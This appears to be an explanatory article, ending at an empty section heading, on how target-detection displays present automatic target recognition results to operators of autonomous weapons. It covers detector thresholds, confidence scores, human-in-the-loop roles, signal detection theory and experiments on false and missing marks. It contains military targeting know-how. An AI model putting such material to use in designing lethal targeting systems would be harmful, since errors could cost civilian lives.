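# Explainable target-detection displays for operators of autonomous weapons

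## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the screen between them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Typically, sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile that people set beforehand (Outlook India, 2026). The weapon can be a flying drone, a missile battery or a gun on a ship. It is autonomous if no person picks the particular target at the time of the attack, so flying without a pilot or using software only to help with navigation does not make it autonomous.

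Autonomous weapons still have human operators. An operator is a person who activates the weapon, supervises it, can stop it or approves targets that software proposes. Operators often cannot see the target directly. They see a screen that shows a video or radar picture overlaid with symbols, along with numbers, warnings and controls. According to Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), control depends on three properties, which the interface has to represent. The operator must be able to monitor the system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability).

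The symbols come from automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and classifies objects in sensor data. Engineers call it aided target recognition when a person decides on the result. The task is nearly as old as radar, whose early operators learned to tell aircraft apart by listening to the returned signal. Much current ATR relies on neural networks trained on large sets of labelled images.

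### From the sensor to the symbol

Suppose a drone with an infrared camera circles over a road as a vehicle drives along it. Several programs process the image before a symbol appears on the operator's screen, and each discards some of the information in it.

The camera turns heat radiation into a grid of brightness values many times a second. The image does not show colour, anything outside the field of view, anything hidden by trees, or any detail smaller than a pixel. If one pixel covers half a metre of ground, a six-metre truck is twelve pixels long. If the drone compresses the video before sending it by radio, more detail is lost. Software on board may then work from a sharper image than the one the operator sees, so the software may be right even when the operator cannot make out the vehicle.

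A detector searches each image for regions that may contain an object. It produces many candidate rectangles, each with a score, and two filters reduce their number. One removes every candidate below a threshold, say 0.5. The other, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring rectangle where several overlap and deletes the rest, so two trucks parked close together can appear as one box. A typical screen does not show the deleted candidates, so the operator cannot tell from it whether the detector found nothing on an unmarked stretch of road or found something and scored it 0.49.

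The classifier assigns the object to a class from a fixed list. A common method gives each class a raw score s and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Let the raw scores be 2.0 for "military truck", 1.5 for "bus" and 0 for "car". The shares come to 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The screen will normally show the winner, "military truck", and perhaps the 0.57. It will not show that "bus" came a fairly close second. The list causes a different loss. A combine harvester is on nobody's list here, yet the formula still distributes the full 1.0 among truck, bus and car, because it has no way to express "none of these" unless the designers add such a class. (In many current systems one network does the detecting and the classifying together. The losses are the same.)

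The 0.57 is a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that a detector assigns to each detection. It combines every source of doubt, such as blur, an odd viewing angle or another class that scores nearly as high, into one number. If the detector is well calibrated, about 57 of every 100 detections with this score will be correct, but the formula doesn't guarantee calibration.

The tracker then links detections in successive images into one moving object. It predicts where a vehicle should be in the next image, looks for a detection near that place, and corrects its estimate. Designers usually make it ignore detections that appear in only one image. This removes much of the noise, but it also removes a person who steps out from behind a wall for a fraction of a second. When the vehicle passes under a bridge, the tracker can continue along the predicted path for a few seconds, during which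 the symbol on the screen shows a predicted position, not a measured one.

Last, the display software draws the symbol, perhaps a red diamond with a short label. The diamond may not show a score, an age or any sign that the position is a prediction. Its colour can also suggest that somebody has already established that the truck belongs to the enemy and that the law permits an attack on it. The classifier only recognises types of object, so a person has to judge both questions using other information.

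### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Military writers classify these weapons by the operator's role in the decision. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief gives the usual three terms. A system with a human in the loop can apply force only after a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person supervises it and can override it. A system with a human out of the loop acts without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

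The arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, so the same blurred symbol on the screen has different consequences in each. If the system needs approval, it does not fire, and a confused or distracted operator lets a target go. If the operator supervises with a veto, the weapon fires unless stopped, so a confused operator allows an attack. If the weapon acts alone after launch, any doubts the operator has by then come too late to matter, and only the screen used for planning could have helped.

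A system that classifies a target but leaves the decision to engage to a person has functions with some degree of autonomy but, as Puscas notes, is not itself autonomous. Its operator depends on the same detection chain and much the same screen as the operator of an autonomous weapon, so experiments on such systems are relevant to autonomous weapons too. The labels also have no agreed legal standing. Outlook India notes that the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it, and whether the operator can intervene before the engagement.

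Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People validate the targets and allocate the munitions. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone attacks incoming Russian drones without human approval of each intercept, but full autonomy is rare, according to the same article. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy for the last stretch of flight, for navigation through jamming or for avoiding collisions.

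A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a weapon that may have chosen its own target. According to Outlook India's account of a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then appeared to select the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names Sudan and the Middle East alongside Ukraine as places where weapons with autonomous capabilities have raised concern. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states still have no binding treaty on these weapons and agreed in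 November 2026 only to spend two years working out an instrument that may or may not be binding.

### Before activation, during operation, in review

People need the display at other times as well as in the seconds before an attack. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) discusses what predictability and understandability mean for military AI. According to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, the study covers both qualities before, during and after a system is used.

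Before activating the weapon, the operator sets the area, the period and the kinds of target. In an example from Puscas, the operator enters coordinates, and the system returns its own along with assessments, such as one of collateral damage. At this stage the operator has to judge whether the weapon suits the place. A display that shows how well the software performed in similar terrain, and what it may do if a bus drives into the area, can help the operator decide against activation. If the weapon will act alone, no later display can make up for a mistake at this stage. The operator may activate it on a general target profile without knowing which object it will strike, or when.

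During operation, the operator has less time and instead needs to know what the system is tracking, what it will do next, how old the picture is, and how to stop the system.

Commanders, engineers, investigators and others may look at the screen afterwards. According to *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), they must establish why the system behaved as it did and why its effects followed. They must also judge whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects, took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm, and followed the law and the rules of engagement. That judgement concerns what a person could have known, so a review needs a record of what the screen showed at the time as well as what the software computed. Reviewers could not learn from a log of the red diamond alone that "bus" scored 0.35, or tell from the scores alone whether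 the operator ever saw them.

### Reliable, predictable, accurate, explained

An autonomous weapon can be reliable, predictable or explainable without being the other two. People who argue about these weapons often treat the three properties as a set when they ask for systems that are "reliable, predictable and explainable".

Reliability is how often the system does its task correctly under stated conditions. A detector that finds 95 of 100 trucks on a dry test range in daylight has a reliability of 95% there, but its reliability in a wet forest at dusk is unknown until someone measures it. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, warns that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in real use as they did in development or testing. Some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating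 AI into Weapons*, expects AI in weapons to bring the reliability problems already seen in self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes.

Predictability is how well an operator can foresee what the system will do in a given situation. It depends on the operator as much as on the system, because someone who has watched a system for a year can foresee more than someone who first saw it last week. Spazian and colleagues therefore argue that predictability and understandability vary with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the surroundings, so neither is static or universally measurable.

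Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* uses two cases to distinguish predictability from reliability. In the first, tests have revealed that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, and soldiers know to look for that error in battle. In the second, an infrared sensor picks up heat from several clustered radiators and the system mistakes it for people, an error that never came up in testing. The two errors lower reliability by the same amount if they occur equally often, but the first is predictable, so a warned operator can correct it. In the radiator case, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

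Information accuracy is how closely the screen matches the world at the moment someone reads it. If the truck is moving at 15 metres per second and the picture is four seconds old, the diamond marking it is 60 metres from the truck's current position, however reliably the classifier recognises trucks. The delay can also cause more serious errors, because a crowd may have gathered in those four seconds without appearing on the screen.

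An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output. A highly reliable system may offer none. For example, it might label 98 of 100 vehicles correctly and show only the labels. An explanation can also be accurate when the output is wrong. Suppose the software labels a crane truck as a "tank", mainly because of the long thin shape of its boom, and highlights that shape as the main reason. The explanation correctly identifies what led to the label, and an operator who sees the boom highlighted has a chance of noticing the mistake.

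Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, divide explanation into three layers. Model explainability is whether people can interpret the algorithm directly or obtain an account of its output afterwards. Explanations are the graphs, images, text or speech that convey this account to a user. The explainable interface arranges them for a particular job, in a form the user can understand and act on. A project can succeed with the algorithm and fail at the interface, for instance by giving a drone operator a diagram that only the programmers can read.

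"Transparency" causes the most confusion of these terms. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, finds it used to mean explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and in arms control it often means the release of information by governments. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, offers narrower definitions that suit the person at the screen. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability gives backward-looking information on the logic, process or factors behind an action or recommendation. Puscas adopts the same distinction and considers real-time transparency arguably more valuable for decisions during a military operation.

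An explanation is backward-looking in that it accounts for output the system has already produced, but that output may precede the attack. When software proposes a target and shows which part of the image led to the proposal, the operator receives an explanation before deciding anything. Time limits how much the operator can use it. The National Academies committee expects that under time pressure explanations will mostly help operators form a better mental model of the system, a working idea of how it behaves, for use in later missions. Specialists disagree on how much information to move out of the live display. Some argue that systems which keep learning will leave operators' mental models out of date, so real-time transparency matters more. Others think that operators in combat will be too busy to assess the machine at all, and that the information belongs in training, briefings and debriefings.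 The committee left the question to further research on different classes of operation and amounts of available time.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Situation awareness is the standard term for what an operator has to know before deciding. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, divided it into three levels, which Puscas illustrates with a tactical commander. At level 1, the commander perceives the location, type and capabilities of friendly and enemy forces. At level 2, the commander understands what these mean, for example how the appearance of several enemy aircraft in an area affects the objectives. At level 3, the commander projects what will happen next, for example that an aircraft, given what it is doing now, will attack in a certain way and area.

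The parts of a target display correspond roughly to these levels. Marks on the image support perception. The class label, confidence score and explanation support understanding, and a forecast of the weapon's next action supports projection. The operator needs all three levels for the weapon as well as the battlefield, because a person can read the battlefield correctly without knowing that the weapon has just switched targets.

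Uncertainty enters at each level too. A model by Endsley and Jones, reproduced in the National Academies report, starts with uncertainty in the data, which comes from missing, conflicting, noisy or late readings and from sensors of doubtful credibility. This is the closest established idea to information accuracy. Uncertainty in comprehension comes from the algorithms that combine and classify the data, and uncertainty in projection comes from the models of what will happen next. The last kind is uncertainty about the decision, meaning whether the chosen action will have the desired result. A single confidence score beside a symbol usually covers only classification. An operator who reads "0.95" as certainty about the whole situation overlooks the age of the data and what may happen before impact.

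A display can damage situation awareness even while the equipment is running. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Puscas attributes the mistake to a poorly designed interface, whose complicated presentation gave the controllers the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. She adds that overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system kept the crew from challenging the identification.

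### Measuring the operator's judgement

A good display should produce appropriate reliance, meaning that the operator accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Puscas takes a related idea, the calibration of trust, from the researchers Lee and See. It describes how closely a person's trust in a machine matches the machine's capabilities. Appropriate reliance is harder to achieve than calibrated trust because it concerns individual decisions. An operator may know that a system is right nine times in ten and still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong.

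Overall accuracy does not show which operators catch the system's errors and which have automation bias, the habit of following the machine instead of checking its proposals. If a system proposes 100 targets and 90 are correct, an operator who approves everything makes 90 correct decisions. A second operator who approves 85 of the correct targets, but rejects the other 5 along with 5 of the 10 false ones, also makes 90 correct decisions. The first operator has approved ten attacks on the wrong objects, and the second has approved five.

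Psychologists have a better tool, signal detection theory. An observer looks at many scenes, some with a target and some without, and answers "target" or "no target" each time. When there is a target, answering "target" is a hit and answering "no target" is a miss. When there is none, answering "target" is a false alarm and answering "no target" is a correct rejection. Let H be the share of scenes with a target that result in hits, and F the share of scenes without a target that result in false alarms.

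The theory assumes that each scene gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from scene to scene along a bell curve. Empty scenes form one curve and target scenes another of the same width, shifted upwards by a distance d'. The observer says "target" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, which lies at a distance c above the midpoint between the two curves. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c). Writing z for the inverse of Φ and solving the two equations yields the formulas that experimenters use:

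d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d', measures how well an operator distinguishes targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how readily the operator says "target", and a negative value indicates a bias toward saying it. For an operator with a hit rate (H) of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10, z(H) is about 1.28 and z(F) is about −1.28, so d' is about 2.56 and c is 0. This operator distinguishes targets well and has no bias toward either answer.

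Now keep the sensitivity and move only the cut-off:

| Observer | H | F | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluctant to say "target" | 0.78 | 0.04 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Quick to say "target" | 0.96 | 0.22 | 2.56 | −0.5 |

All three observers see equally well. The quick observer finds more targets than the neutral one but raises false alarms at more than twice the rate. If a new display turned neutral observers into quick ones, a trial that counted only the targets found would show an improvement from 90% to 96%, even though the observers were no better at telling a truck from a bus. A c of 0 is also not always the correct setting. A force may want its operators to be reluctant if a false alarm means an attack on civilians, whereas a ship's crew under missile attack has reason to accept more false alarms.

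The software also has a criterion, which is the detector's 0.5 threshold. Lowering it to 0.3 produces more hits and more false alarms but does not change the detector's ability to separate trucks from background.

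## Marking detections on the sensor image

A mark, the simplest thing a target display adds to the sensor image, is a box, outline, arrow or icon that directs the operator's eyes to one place. It reduces how much the operator has to search, sometimes greatly. It also changes how the operator looks at the rest of the image, including unmarked objects.

### Where the mark sits and what it covers

A box around a truck shows exactly which object the software has detected, but its lines hide the pixels they cross. On a truck twelve pixels long, those may include the ones that distinguish it from a bus. An icon floating above the truck keeps it visible, but in a dense column of vehicles the operator may not be able to tell which one the icon belongs to. If the truck is outside the field of view, the display can only show an arrow at the edge. Designers can also put the marks on a separate screen,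 but then the operator has to look away from the image and find the place again. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, ran two experiments on this choice, which they treat as a trade-off between the clutter of an overlay and the scanning that a hand-held display requires.

A mark can hinder the operator even when it is placed accurately. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) seated eight civilians and eight army personnel in a small room with hilly terrain projected on its walls. The participants searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines through glasses that simulated a helmet display. For all the tanks and half the mines, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into a reticle, a small aiming frame, once the target came into view. Half the participants saw the reticle on top of the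 target, while the other half saw it at a fixed place low on the display, where it signalled only that the target was somewhere in view.

Participants then had to tell friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones by the direction the targets faced. They were more accurate with the fixed reticle, and the army personnel were also 0.6 seconds faster with it. Yeh and colleagues point out that a reticle over the target can hide the markings a scout needs to identify it. It is uncertain whether that explains the result, because the average includes the soldier targets, which never had a reticle.

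Some marks also name the object. A bare box leaves the identification to the operator, whereas a label such as "military truck" lets the operator accept an identification without looking closely. Such labels mostly helped in older experiments reviewed in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997). Weisgerber and Savage had people identify seven classes of ship in infrared images, with software that suggested a class and was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At all three levels, people identified more ships with the suggestions than without them. Even suggestions that were right half the time could help, because a random guess among seven classes is right only about 14% of the time.

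When Kibbe and Weisgerber limited decision time to between two and eight seconds, only the 70% and 90% versions brought a significant improvement. Averages like these do not show how often people accepted a wrong label, which is the most important figure for a weapon.

### Choosing which detections appear

When targets are rare, the false marks that come with a lower detector threshold soon outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 objects pass through the image in a day and 20 of them are military trucks. If the detector is as sensitive as the three observers in the earlier table (d' = 2.56), it produces these marks:

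| Threshold | Trucks marked (of 20) | Other objects marked (of 980) | Share of marks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Middle | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Low | 19 | 216 | 8% |

At the middle threshold, the detector classifies 90% of all objects correctly, but about five in six of its marks are wrong. The low threshold detects one more truck but more than doubles the number of false marks.

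Designers can also limit the number of marks. The detector used by See and colleagues returned 0 to 51 regions per radar image, and they displayed the four strongest. A limit keeps the image readable, but a limit of four drops the fifth-strongest detection however good it is, and lets weak detections through when an image has few strong ones.

They settled on four because earlier studies had found that people tolerate few false marks. In one, by Jauer and colleagues (1986), operators designated the right target 67% of the time both without marks and with three false marks per image. They reached 90% with one false mark per image and 93% with marks but no false ones. Fulkerson (1980) always marked the true target and added one, four or eight false marks. Participants did significantly better than with no marks only when there was one false mark. They found more than four false marks distracting,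 but they also found too few disconcerting.

See and colleagues then ran their own experiment. Twelve volunteers, none with operational experience of radar, looked for a Scud missile launcher in 180 radar images, once with four boxes on each image and once without. Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a van. The boxes made almost no difference on average. People located the launcher in 79% of the images with or without them, in about five and a half seconds, with a d' of 1.8. Only their confidence rose, from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

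That average combined a gain and a loss. When the boxes covered all three vehicles, people located the launcher 88% of the time. When all four boxes were false, they managed only 71%, significantly worse than with no boxes. The terrain made a large difference:

| Terrain | No boxes | All four boxes false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open ground | 95% | 100% |
| Along a line of trees | 80% | 61% |
| Among scattered trees | 63% | 51% |

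On open ground, people could see the launcher and ignored the false boxes. They did worse with the false boxes where they could not easily check them, which is also where they most needed help. But the comparison is imperfect because the figures without boxes cover all 180 images, while the false boxes appeared only on the one third where the software had failed to single out any of the three vehicles. Those images may have been harder for people too, so the boxes may not account for all of the drop in performance.

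### False marks and missing marks

If a detector often marks the wrong objects, the operator may stop responding to its marks, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. An operator whose detector often misses targets may learn to search the unmarked areas more carefully. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which error does more harm. In some, false marks were worse, in others there was no difference, and in a few, people trusted a system prone to false marks more than one prone to misses.

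Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared missed targets with false alarms in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 people (83 students and 57 online workers, not a military sample) to click on every tank in still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. A tank icon floated above each object that the software had supposedly detected. One group saw pictures in which some tanks had no icon, while the other saw pictures in which every tank had an icon but so did some houses. The share of objects treated correctly varied in six steps from 25% to 100%, and everyone also searched nine scenes without icons as a baseline.

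Even a few false icons made people perform worse than they did on their own, but missing icons never did. The group with false icons was more than four times as likely to miss tanks as the other group, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. This is strange because anyone in the group with false icons who clicked on every icon would have found every tank.

Monfort and colleagues think the reason is that people gave up on careful searching. As false icons became more common, people spent less time on each scene, whereas people with missing icons searched for longer and reported more mental strain. People also accepted more of the false icons as these increased, so this was not the "cry wolf" effect. False icons did more harm at longer distances, presumably because people could not check an icon against a vehicle they could barely see. Monfort and colleagues suggest that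 if the software is not reliable enough at long range, designers could mark only the closer targets and tell operators to search the distance themselves.

The difference between the groups may be exaggerated because they had different numbers of tanks to find. At the 25% setting, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks across its nine scenes, while the group with false icons had 9 tanks and 27 marked houses. Searchers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which may explain part of the harm attributed to false icons. All the tanks were also in full view, and Monfort and colleagues expect that missing icons could be the worse error in a harder search.

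The experiment also bears on who should set the threshold. Some sensors in development let operators adjust it. A soldier has good reason to set it low, because an enemy he misses may kill him, but the many false marks that result may make him miss more enemies. He may not notice this effect, since trust in the system fell by similar amounts in both groups even though their performance differed so much. Monfort and colleagues therefore want limits on the adjustment, training, or both.

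Designers can set separate thresholds for marking an object and for attacking it. A supervised weapon could faintly mark low-scoring objects for the operator to inspect, but treat only objects with much higher scores as targets. If one threshold controls both, an operator who lowers it to see more objects also increases the number that the weapon may attack.

### Attention drawn away from unmarked objects

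Correct marks can also draw attention away from more important targets nearby, an effect that Yeh and colleagues measured in a 1998 experiment and call cognitive tunnelling. On one trial in ten, the terrain contained a nuclear device as well as the usual tank or soldier, always within 15 degrees of it. The experimenters never marked the device, but they told participants to give it priority over every other target and drew it with higher contrast than the rest. Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank marked with an arrow.

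The 19-point gap may not carry over to real operators, who could keep looking after finding the tank. In the experiment, each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so the device counted as missed whenever the participant reported the tank first, and the arrow led people to the tank quickly. The mark was also not the only difference between the two cases, because tanks and soldiers look different. Even with no mark nearby, people missed the device more than a quarter of the time but found nearly all the targets they expected, so rarity alone evidently causes many misses.

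In a later experiment, reported in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with marks that were either 100% or 75% reliable. The marks again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were weaker at 75% reliability. More realistic imagery made people rely more on the marks when the marks were reliable. A force that improves its detector should therefore expect its operators to look less carefully at anything the detector does not mark.

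This seems to contradict Monfort and colleagues, whose participants coped well with missing marks, but the situations differed in two ways. Monfort's participants knew that the software missed tanks, because they had trained with a version that was right only 25% of the time, and the unmarked tanks looked just like the marked ones. The nuclear device was a different kind of object from the marked ones, and participants had no hint from its missing mark that the marks were incomplete. It resembles an object that is missing from the classifier's list.

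The unmarked object on a weapon operator's display may be a group of people beside the truck. A detector built to find military vehicles will not mark them, however well it works, but their presence may determine whether the attack is lawful. None of these experiments used civilians as the unmarked object, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

Researchers are still studying the problem, using current headsets. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room of 48 objects for one they had seen beforehand, helped by several kinds of mark that were occasionally wrong.

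### Recommendations for soldiers' sights

Marks are hard to place in a rifle sight because they share a small view with the aiming point. The US Army plans to add target recognition to such sights, and *Intelligent squad weapon* (2019), a paper by Geuss and other army researchers, discusses how to present the results to the soldier. Geuss and colleagues expect the software to make mistakes because targets are often partly hidden, the training data are imperfect, and the software cannot take account of the context that makes someone a threat. They want the soldier to be able to correct the system so that it can adapt with less training data.

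Several of the same researchers, led by Larkin, turned these concerns into seven display recommendations in the DSIAC Journal (2020), a publication of a US Defense Department information centre. They object to "hard highlighting", the usual sharp-edged box that is either present or absent. On a battlefield, a person may carry a rifle behind a bush, hide it or draw it. A display that sorts people into threats and non-threats would keep switching that person's box between green and red. The flicker would attract the soldier's attention whether or not the change mattered. A box around a definite non-threat might also stand out more than one around a doubtful threat.

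Their alternative is soft highlighting. The display gives everyone it detects a faint glow in a single colour, with no sharp edge, and the glow brightens as the probability of a threat rises. A person who scores just under the threshold still shows faintly instead of vanishing.

The recommendations have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Recommendation | Support offered in the article |
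| --- | --- |
| Show threat on a continuous scale | A study of soft highlighting in visual search; weak results for hard marks in tumour screening |
| Highlight the target itself, not a region around it | Laboratory research on attention and visual memory |
| Build certainty into the highlight | Studies of how people read uncertainty, including on hurricane maps |
| Try yellow | Two simulator experiments that used yellow |
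| Change the highlight gradually | Laboratory research on distraction by sudden changes |
| Test with threats that change | Reasoning about battlefield conditions |
| Test with unmarked targets and false marks | Reasoning from signal detection theory |

The case for soft highlighting is the most relevant to the experiments above. Marks can make unmarked targets harder to detect, and Kneusel and Mozer (2017) proposed soft highlighting to reduce this effect. But the article cites no trial in which soldiers used its proposed glow, and it describes its recommendations as initial.

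The evidence for marking detections in yellow is limited. Larkin and colleagues reason that soldiers could confuse red with the reticle and green with foliage, and that colour-blind soldiers may have trouble with both colours. They cite two studies that used yellow successfully (Tombu, Ueno and Lamb, 2016; Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017). Both took place in indoor simulators, and Larkin and colleagues report no comparison with another colour from either study. How yellow looks in sunlight or against dry grass remains to be tested.

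The article also allows the glow to show both priority and certainty, so a probable minor threat and a doubtful serious one could be equally bright. In the article's hurricane example, forecast maps show a cone that widens as the storm's future path becomes less certain, and many people think this means the storm is growing. A soldier could similarly read a brighter glow as "more dangerous" when it only means "more certain".

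The last two recommendations are about testing and would apply to any kind of mark. Larkin and colleagues want trials in which people hide weapons, carry them through brush or suddenly produce them, and the highlight changes to match. They also want the software in those trials to mark some harmless people as threats and leave some real threats unmarked. A trial with only correct marks would not reveal the harm from false boxes that See and colleagues measured or the neglect of unmarked objects that Yeh and colleagues found.

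## Showing how often the system is right and how sure it is

A display can show two kinds of number to help an operator decide which marks to believe. The first is the system's record in tests. For example, on dry roads in daylight, 92 of every 100 objects it labelled "military truck" were military trucks. The second is the confidence score for the object on the screen now, such as the 0.57 in the earlier truck example. Unlike the record, which stays the same from one truck to the next, the score changes with every detection. But the score means little until someone has checked a large number of such scores against the real objects.

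If a display shows "92%" beside a symbol without indicating whether that is the system's past accuracy or its confidence in this detection, the operator may take it as a judgement on this particular truck. If it is past accuracy, it is an average that includes much clearer images than the current one.

### What operators do with an error rate

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had an aid that answered only yes or no and was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level, students more often relied on the aid too much than too little, which is most worrying at 60%, where the aid was only slightly better than guessing.

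Later experiments also found under-reliance. In three experiments with nearly 275 students, published by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues in 2002, people tended to prefer their own judgement to the aid's. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) followed how trust changed with experience. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not warrant them.

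Explaining the system's errors to operators is safe only if the explanation helps them find those errors. An operator who is told "The software sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers" can check for a shadow. "The software had limited training data" makes the errors seem excusable but doesn't help the operator catch them.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on the same problem with an identification aid for infantry. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal to whoever the soldier is checking, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device can only report "unknown", because the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

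The chance that a person reported as "unknown" is an enemy depends on who else is in the area. Suppose there are 20 enemies and 100 friendly soldiers, five of whom have broken transponders. If the soldier checks everyone once, the device reports 25 people as unknown, and 20 of them (80%) are enemies. If the soldier also checks 75 civilians, who carry no transponders, the share of enemies among the unknowns falls to 20%, even though the device works as well as before.

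Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), had 24 people do a simulated version of this task with aids of different reliability, and told half of them how reliable each aid was. To measure reliance they used the criterion from signal detection theory. A person who uses the aid sensibly should become quicker to shoot at unknowns when most unknowns are enemies, and slower when most are not. The best criterion follows from a formula:

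c* = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d'

Here p is the share of unknowns who are enemies, and k is how many times worse it is to shoot a friend than to let an enemy go. Suppose a soldier's own eyesight gives a d' of 2 and both mistakes are equally bad (k = 1). If 80% of unknowns are enemies, c* is −0.69, which means the soldier should be quick to shoot. If 20% are, c* is +0.69. If shooting a friend is ten times worse, c* is +0.46 even when 80% of unknowns are enemies, so the soldier should hesitate. Comparing a participant's actual criterion with the best one, c*, shows whether they relied on the aid too much or too little.

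Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their criterion to it more appropriately than those who did not. According to Bryant, people had difficulty working out the reliability for themselves. Those who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about reliability did not correlate strongly with reliance. In a second experiment in the project, changing how users activated the aid and how it gave its answer affected their trust but generally not their reliance. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace measuring users' decisions.

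The result supports showing operators how often the system is right, but the experimenters could state the correct reliability because they controlled how many enemies appeared. In the field, somebody would have to know how many civilians were nearby to state it correctly. The project had planned a field evaluation, but Bryant reports that the team found no exercise that allowed enough experimental control.

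### When one overall figure misleads

Suppose a detector is right 97% of the time in clear weather and 62% of the time in snow. If 80% of its test images show clear weather and the rest show snow, its overall accuracy is 90%. A unit that uses it in a winter when snow falls on four days out of five will get about 69%, because the 90% figure is based on the mix of weather in the test.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite images, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. An operator told only the 60% figure would have expected at least twice the accuracy Maven achieved in snow. These figures may no longer hold. *Army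 Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025) describes more recent army work on recognising tanks.

The overall figure also averages across types of target. If nine in ten test vehicles are trucks, a detector can do well overall while confusing most ambulances with armoured carriers. The figure also combines missed targets with false marks, which did different amounts of harm in the tank-icon experiment.

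Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, points out that research on reliability has mostly looked at the error rate and almost completely ignored how errors are spread over time. Two detectors can each make 10 mistakes in 100 detections, one at scattered moments and the other all in a row as the sun goes down. An operator could learn to distrust the second detector at dusk, but only if the display or the training connects the errors with the time of day.

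The display can instead show the record for the conditions closest to the present ones, such as "trucks, snow, 3 km", but every subdivision leaves fewer tests. If the 62% for snow comes from 50 images, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 75%. A detector that has made no mistakes in 20 tests may still have an error rate of nearly 14%. Showing "31 of 50" rather than "62%" lets the operator see how few tests there were. Where nobody has tested the system in anything like the present conditions, the display should show "no record" rather than the overall figure.

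Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that past reviews found automation interferes with performance when it is less than 70% reliable. He warns that this threshold is an average over very different studies and needs more examination before anyone applies it to target identification. His later experiment with tank icons supports the warning, since even a few false icons did harm.

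### Confidence that changes from case to case

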